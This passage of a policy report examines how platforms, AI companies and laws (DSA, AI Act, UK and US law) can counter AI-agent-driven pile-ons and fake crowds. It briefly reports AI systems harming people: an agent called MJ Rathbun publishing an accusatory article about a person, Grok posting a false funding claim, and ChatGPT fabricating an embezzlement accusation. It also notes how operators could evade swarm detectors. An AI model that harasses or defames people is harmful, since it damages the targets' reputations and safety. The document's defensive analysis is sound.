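Companies already share some of their findings with one another. OpenAI told Anthropic about an operator in Kenya who had returned to its platform, and Anthropic then found the batches of 50 tweets on its own service. Meta gave OpenAI the lead that exposed the Russian operator writing about Africa, and banned the Facebook Pages that had carried his posts. Companies also get tips from outside researchers. One from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the operation in the Central African Republic.

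Companies mainly share indicators, such as account names, web addresses and hashtags. Anthropic published a sample of the French agency's fake news sites and an identifier that linked them all to one hosting account. Other companies can use that identifier to search for more sites without seeing anyone's conversations. Anthropic also says it sent indicators to the platforms where the Bangladeshi videos had appeared, and to industry and research partners in several other cases.

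These exchanges seem to work best once someone has identified an operation. They are less suited to a pile-on that lasts five days, or to an organiser who asks each of four companies for an unremarkable number of replies. To catch such an organiser, the companies would have to compare targets before any of them had good evidence of a campaign. That could mean sharing the names of private people whom customers have complained about, including many who received only one, honest complaint.

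A mistaken lead can also do more damage when several companies act on it. If one company wrongly labels an activist a bot operator, she could lose her accounts with all of them. After the tip about Kenya, Anthropic investigated the activity on its own service before removing the account. A company that receives a list of suspicious accounts should also investigate before removing any, and tell the sender when its own evidence clears someone.

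## What platforms and governments can do

An organiser who runs an open-weight model doesn't need to send requests to a model provider, but still needs a platform to get posts to people. Platforms decide which posts to show, how easily users can share them, and whose replies reach the person under attack. Governments can require platforms to take precautions, and can punish campaign operators if they can find them.

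### Ranking that rewards anger less

Ranking by predicted engagement tends to favour hostile posts, partly because angry replies count as engagement. Two groups of researchers have tested what happens when people see fewer such posts. Participants installed browser extensions that rearranged their feeds, so the researchers didn't need a platform's help.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,256 American users of X in the summer before the 2024 election. *Science* published a later version in 2025. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or distrust of other people, and counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. After three days without changes, a browser extension spent a week moving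 hostile posts down some participants' feeds and adding them to others'. Each group had a control group whose feeds didn't change.

| Difference from the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts seen | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger while scrolling (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

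This is good evidence that a feed can make people angrier, since the researchers assigned the feeds at random and about three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience. But the changes were small. Warmth rose by 2.1 degrees, with a likely range of 0.2 to 4.1, and the emotional effects had faded by the final survey. Participants also didn't repost or reply at a reliably different rate, and the experiment concerned hostility between parties rather than attacks on private individuals. So it doesn't show that a calmer feed would keep people from joining a pile-on.

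*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. For six months, participants saw either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives. Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small effect. One alternative, which promoted compassionate and reasoned posts and demoted insults and moral outrage, reduced hostility by 0.042 standard deviations. Another, which promoted constructive posts without demoting anything, had no reliable effect. The difference between these two could be due to chance.

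Platforms may fear losing users if they make feeds less angry. In this study, the alternative rankings reduced daily use per person by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences overall, though the difference was not reliable for the ranking that demoted outrage.

Both studies probably understate what a platform could achieve. They changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, and only on their computers. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, outraged posts would also get fewer likes, and people who learn from likes what to post might write fewer such posts. Stray and colleagues expect people who post to adapt in this way, but their experiment couldn't measure it.

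Software that demotes moral outrage will also demote justified outrage. Many #MeToo posts, for example, would have scored high for outrage. A platform can avoid some of this by no longer treating angry replies as a reason to show a post to more people, and by ignoring likes from accounts it suspects are fake. The author's followers would still see the post.

### Friction before sharing

Friction means adding a small step before someone shares or posts. In 2020, Twitter began asking people whether they wanted to read an article before retweeting it, and reported that they opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt. Before that year's US election, it also prompted people to add a comment when they retweeted. Total sharing fell by 20%, but many of the added comments were a single word, and Twitter dropped the change in December. In a later experiment, it asked people to reconsider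 replies that its software flagged as offensive. People who got these prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than people who didn't.

These effects came from real platforms, but Twitter measured them itself, and none of the tests involved a pile-on. Friction such as an extra click won't stop an AI agent, but it works on the recruited strangers who do most of the posting, many of whom share accusations they haven't read.

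Friction, such as an extra step before sharing, may slow an accusation without changing what anyone thinks of it. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment that reduced reshared posts in Facebook users' feeds and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Slowing the accusation could still help the target of a pile-on, who suffers more from the number of people who join in than from their private opinions. The extra step also slows people sharing a true warning, so a platform should reserve it for posts spreading unusually fast among people who haven't opened the link.

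### Limits on replies from strangers

Platforms can also protect the target directly. Instagram has a setting that temporarily hides comments and message requests from people who don't follow the user or started following them only recently. X lets authors restrict who can reply to a post. But the target has to know about these settings and turn them on, often while hundreds of messages are arriving.

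A platform could offer the protection automatically. If a private person normally gets five replies a day and suddenly gets 500, the platform could hold replies from accounts with no earlier connection to her and ask whether she wants to see them. A friend or colleague could then check the held messages for threats and save the evidence. Because the hold would depend on earlier connections, it would work equally well against people and agents, even if new accounts varied their insults, and nobody would have to decide whether the crowd was fake.

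Such a limit would probably have held back most of the comments on the Pittsburgh clinic's video, because only five of about 800 commenters were from Pennsylvania. It wouldn't have stopped the phone calls or the reviews on other sites. Companies shouldn't get the limit on the same terms. Nearly all of an airline's unhappy passengers are strangers to it, so an automatic limit would let the airline hide complaints just when it had treated many people badly. For companies, platforms could group repetitive replies but leave them visible.

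### Notes on misleading posts

X's Community Notes lets users add a note giving context to a misleading post. The note appears only if contributors who have usually disagreed with one another rate it helpful, which makes it hard for one side to use notes to attack the other. Meta has introduced a similar system.

Notes reduce the spread of the posts they appear on, according to earlier research reviewed by Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*. Their own study tested whether users behave differently after being corrected. It covered 57,935 posts by 19,854 accounts. About half of the posts had received a visible note, and the rest were similar posts with a proposed note that X never displayed. The researchers compared what users in the two groups posted in the four weeks before and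 after the note appeared, or would have appeared.

Authors posted about as much after a first correction as before it. The estimated change was −0.1%, with a likely range of −2.7% to 2.6%, so a large effect is unlikely. The researchers also detected no change in the number of misleading posts. The quarter of accounts that had been most misleading beforehand posted 10.2% more after a correction. They may also have posted more misleading material, but the evidence for that is weaker.

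A language model judged which posts were misleading, and X didn't choose at random which notes to display, so the accounts may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see. The study also left out replies and reposts, which make up much of a pile-on. Still, a platform shouldn't expect a note to reform a persistent accuser. A note is more useful on the original accusation, if it appears early enough. Notes often don't, because contributors need time to agree and X displays only a small share of the notes they propose.

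### Continuous detection and a shared observatory

To counter swarms of AI agents, Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms continuously monitor live traffic for unlikely patterns of coordination, and that outsiders audit the results. Detection would be based on who is acting together rather than what they are saying, so no one would have to decide which opinions are true. Users could also turn on an "AI shield", which would label posts that probably came from a swarm and let users hide them.

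Continuous detection would shorten the delay between an attack and a response, which matters when a pile-on lasts five days. But real protesters also act in bursts, so the system would keep flagging some of them by mistake. Campaign operators could train agents to imitate a genuine movement, or report real critics as bots to confuse the system. A government that could order a platform to suppress "coordinated" accounts could use that power against the opposition. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge these dangers. They want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and to provide a way to correct errors.

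They also propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would collect evidence from many platforms and publish verified reports. Today each company sees part of a campaign and chooses when to share leads. An observatory could combine the evidence and check companies' claims, such as X's about the data-centre accounts.

An observatory would need access to data that platforms prefer not to share, and a central collection of suspected accounts would be a surveillance risk. Schroeder and colleagues would limit the observatory to a narrow set of privacy-preserving data. That limit makes sense for public accusations, but the observatory would miss abuse sent by private message unless the victim reported it.

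### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Checking that a person is behind each account would make false crowds harder to create, and it wouldn't necessarily require real names. Under the "verified-yet-anonymous" posting that Schroeder and colleagues favour, a trusted body could check someone once and issue a digital credential. The platform could then confirm that the holder is a real person who hasn't already registered without learning who she is, so an activist could keep her pseudonym. An organiser who wanted 500 accounts would need 500 people or their stolen credentials.

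The weak point of verification is whoever checks people's identities. Millions of people have no official identification, and fingerprints or face scans create new privacy risks. If the issuer keeps a record linking credentials to names, a court or a hostile government may demand it. Criminals can hijack verified accounts, and poor people may rent theirs out. A verified person can also let an agent write everything she posts. Verification should therefore remain optional, and platforms shouldn't hide everyone who declines it.

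Even optional verification disadvantages people who don't have it. Schroeder and colleagues warn that platforms flooded with agents may come to rely on badges, follower counts and existing fame, which would push ordinary people out of view. That would hurt a former employee with an honest complaint and 30 followers more than the company she is complaining about.

A small fee per account is simpler. At $1 a month, a farm of 200,000 accounts would cost $200,000 a month, but a campaign with 500 accounts would cost only $500. That is ten times the price of 500 phone checks on X, but still affordable for someone who wants to ruin a rival. Payment also does little to verify identity, and a paid badge can make an agent look more trustworthy than a real customer. SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that anyone could buy X's "verified" status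 without a meaningful check, which the Commission found deceptive.

### Ending payment for fake engagement

Platforms have a financial reason to tolerate some fake accounts. These accounts raise the user and engagement figures that attract advertisers, and users often can't tell convincing bots from people, so they don't leave in protest. Some platforms also share advertising revenue with popular accounts, so an outrage campaign can earn money. Platforms can also collect advertising fees from fake accounts, as they did when the Riga researchers bought such accounts and ran advertisements from them.

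Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms stop paying for content that swarms spread, subtract fake engagement before ranking posts or sharing revenue, and be required to publish audited figures for bot traffic. Without audits, a company that removes more bots looks as if it is shrinking. Governments could enforce such rules by having advertising markets or app stores exclude platforms that refuse to comply.

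These measures would hurt people who sell fake engagement or provoke anger for money. They would do little to deter a government that wants to silence a dissident, or a parent who wants revenge on a teacher, because neither expects to be paid. Removing an app from stores would also punish millions of innocent users, so a fine is a better first penalty.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services in the European Union, places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users there. The central duty, described in *Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026), is to assess and then reduce the risks that arise from how their services are built and used. The assessment must cover threats to elections, public debate and fundamental rights, and whether fake or automated accounts make those threats worse. It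 therefore has to cover swarms of AI agents.

In May 2026, the Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million over a vague assessment that relied on general information about online retail. Sarah K (2026) notes in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article for the Center for Countering Digital Hate, that Temu should have examined its own service, including whether its recommendations promoted illegal products. By the same reasoning, a social network should examine whether its own ranking promotes pile-ons.

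The DSA also entitles qualified researchers to study public data on these platforms and to apply for some non-public data. This could help outsiders measure reach instead of guessing it from likes. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access, according to eucrim's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*. The Commission accepted X's plan to comply in July 2026. X's owner, Elon Musk, is trying to overturn the fine, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government has said it will support him.

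The European Commission has issued three fines under the Digital Services Act so far, none of them for letting a coordinated campaign spread. The third, €550 million for AliExpress, was over counterfeit goods. The closest case concerns TikTok, where Romanian authorities reported large disinformation campaigns and the use of bots after the first round of the country's presidential election in November 2024. The Commission opened proceedings that December, according to its *List designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*. Nearly two years later, DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026) reported that the Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence. TikTok could eventually be fined up to 6% of its turnover, but the process is too slow to help people who are under attack now.

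The Commission has also started to examine ranking. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X's recommendations and chatbot, Grok. On 6 November it told TikTok to change its "For You" feed, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). The finding against TikTok is preliminary and isn't about campaigns, but it suggests that the Commission is willing to use the DSA to challenge how a feed is designed.

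The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't bind an agent's operator and affects them only if a platform removes the agent's accounts. When a platform removes a person's account, the Act requires the platform to explain its decision and, unless it is a small company, hear an appeal. This helps protect real customers whom a detector has mistaken for bots.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT in August 2026, making it the first AI chatbot subject to the strictest rules of the EU's Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. Because the designation treats ChatGPT as a search engine, it is unclear how far OpenAI will have to consider posts that users write with ChatGPT and publish elsewhere.

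### Labels under the AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires transparency about AI, has applied since 2 August 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that generated text, images, audio and video must carry a mark that software can read. Lawmakers postponed other parts of the Act that summer, but in Article 50 they delayed only this marking duty, and only for systems already on sale before 2 August. Those systems had until 2 December to comply, so the duty now covers them too.

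Most of these duties fall on providers. They also have to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. This seems to cover an agent that argues with strangers in a comment thread. The operator, whom the Act calls a "deployer", has to disclose deepfakes and any AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

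The Act has several gaps that matter for outrage campaigns. It doesn't count people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities as deployers, so a hobbyist who runs an agent like MJ Rathbun may have no duty to disclose anything. A firm that sells smear campaigns would have a duty to disclose AI-generated text, but only if the text is meant to inform the public, and 200 insults to a teacher hardly fit that description. An operator can also remove the mark from AI-generated text by rewording it with a model that doesn't add one.

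Authorities have had only four months to enforce these rules. The Commission adopted guidelines on them in July, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), and COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes a voluntary code on marking AI content. Labels will probably help most with businesses that intend to obey the law, because an operator who invents 50 angry customers is unlikely to label them.

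### British and American law

The UK's Online Safety Act applies to services with links to the UK that let users post or search. Since March 2025, they have had to assess the risk of illegal content and remove it when they learn of it. The Act treats posts made with automated tools much like other users' posts, so these duties cover threats posted by an agent. But insults and unfair reviews are usually legal, and the Act doesn't generally require platforms to protect adults from them. The Act also includes a duty for the largest services to let adults verify their identity and filter out unverified users, but this duty didn't take effect in 2025.

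The Act's criminal offences can apply to operators. One is sending a message that the sender knows is false, intending it to cause more than trivial harm. In August 2024, a court jailed a man for three months for this offence after he pretended on TikTok that rioters were chasing him. An operator who tells an agent to spread a lie could also commit it, but one who didn't know what the agent would write probably doesn't. In an early penalty against a platform, the regulator, Ofcom, fined 4chan £20,000 in October 2025. The fine was for ignoring requests for information, not for raids by 4chan's users.

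California's 2018 bot disclosure law applies to people who use bots and places no duty on platforms. It forbids hiding that an account is a bot only when the operator aims to deceive people into buying or selling something or to influence their vote. It therefore doesn't cover a fake crowd that demands a teacher's dismissal, and probably doesn't cover one that tells people not to eat at a restaurant. A prosecutor also has to prove that the operator meant to mislead. Disclosure laws in Utah and Maine focus on businesses that use AI to deal with consumers.

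| Law | Whom it mainly binds | Does it reach an agent's operator? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines | No, except through action on accounts |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers, and some operators | Yes, if the use is professional and the content is covered |
| UK Online Safety Act | Platforms and search services | Yes, for some threats and deliberate falsehoods |
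| California's bot law | People who use bots | Yes, for deceptive sales and election messages |

A general duty to disclose that an account is automated would fill the gap in California's law and put little burden on honest operators. But it might raise constitutional problems in the United States, because the right to free speech covers some anonymous speech and because people who use a model to draft their own posts may fear that the duty covers them.

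### Who is liable when an agent attacks someone

If an agent defames or harasses someone, the victim can try to hold three parties responsible: the operator, the model provider, and the platform or website that hosts the attack.

The operator is the most natural party to hold liable, because the operator gave the agent its goal, its accounts and its freedom to publish. Blaming the agent is a poor excuse. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument from Air Canada, which had suggested that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own misleading advice about fares, and held the airline liable. That was a small consumer claim, though, and liability for defamation often depends on what the defendant knew. An operator who never read a post didn't know it was false, so a private plaintiff in the United States would typically argue that it was careless to let the agent publish unsupervised.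 A public figure has to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility, which is much harder.

Once someone has complained about an agent, its operator can no longer claim not to know what it is doing. If MJ Rathbun had kept publishing false accusations after the attack and its operator had left it running, the operator would have been in a much weaker legal position. Shambaugh might still have struggled to sue over the original article, because much of it accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and American courts often treat such accusations as opinion. Harassment laws are also limited. In England, for example, the victim normally has to show a course of conduct, and one article isn't enough.

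Providers have had mixed results in court. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist didn't publish the claim, and the court held that a reasonable reader in his position wouldn't have taken it as fact, partly because ChatGPT displayed warnings about errors. That reasoning would help a provider less if its model wrote a public post, because people reading the post wouldn't see those warnings.

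In September 2025 a Hamburg court granted an interim injunction against xAI after Grok, posting from its own account on X, made a false statement about how the campaign group Campact was funded. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement. But xAI both supplied the model and ran the account, so the ruling does not cover an agent that a private operator has set up with another company's model. A court would have reason to blame the provider less if the operator had written a hostile personality file or removed safeguards.

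Hosts have the most legal protection. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of content that someone else provided, so GitHub would probably be safe from a claim over MJ Rathbun's article. It is much less clear that Section 230 protects an AI provider, because its model composes the words. In the EU, a host can become liable if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly, so a target there should send the host a precise notice with the link, the false statement and the evidence against it.

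All of this assumes the target can find the operator. An American plaintiff can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to make a platform hand over its account records, but those may contain only a rented phone number and a disguised address. Even a successful search can take months and cost more than the damages, so for most people it is quicker to file a complaint with the host and limit who can contact them.
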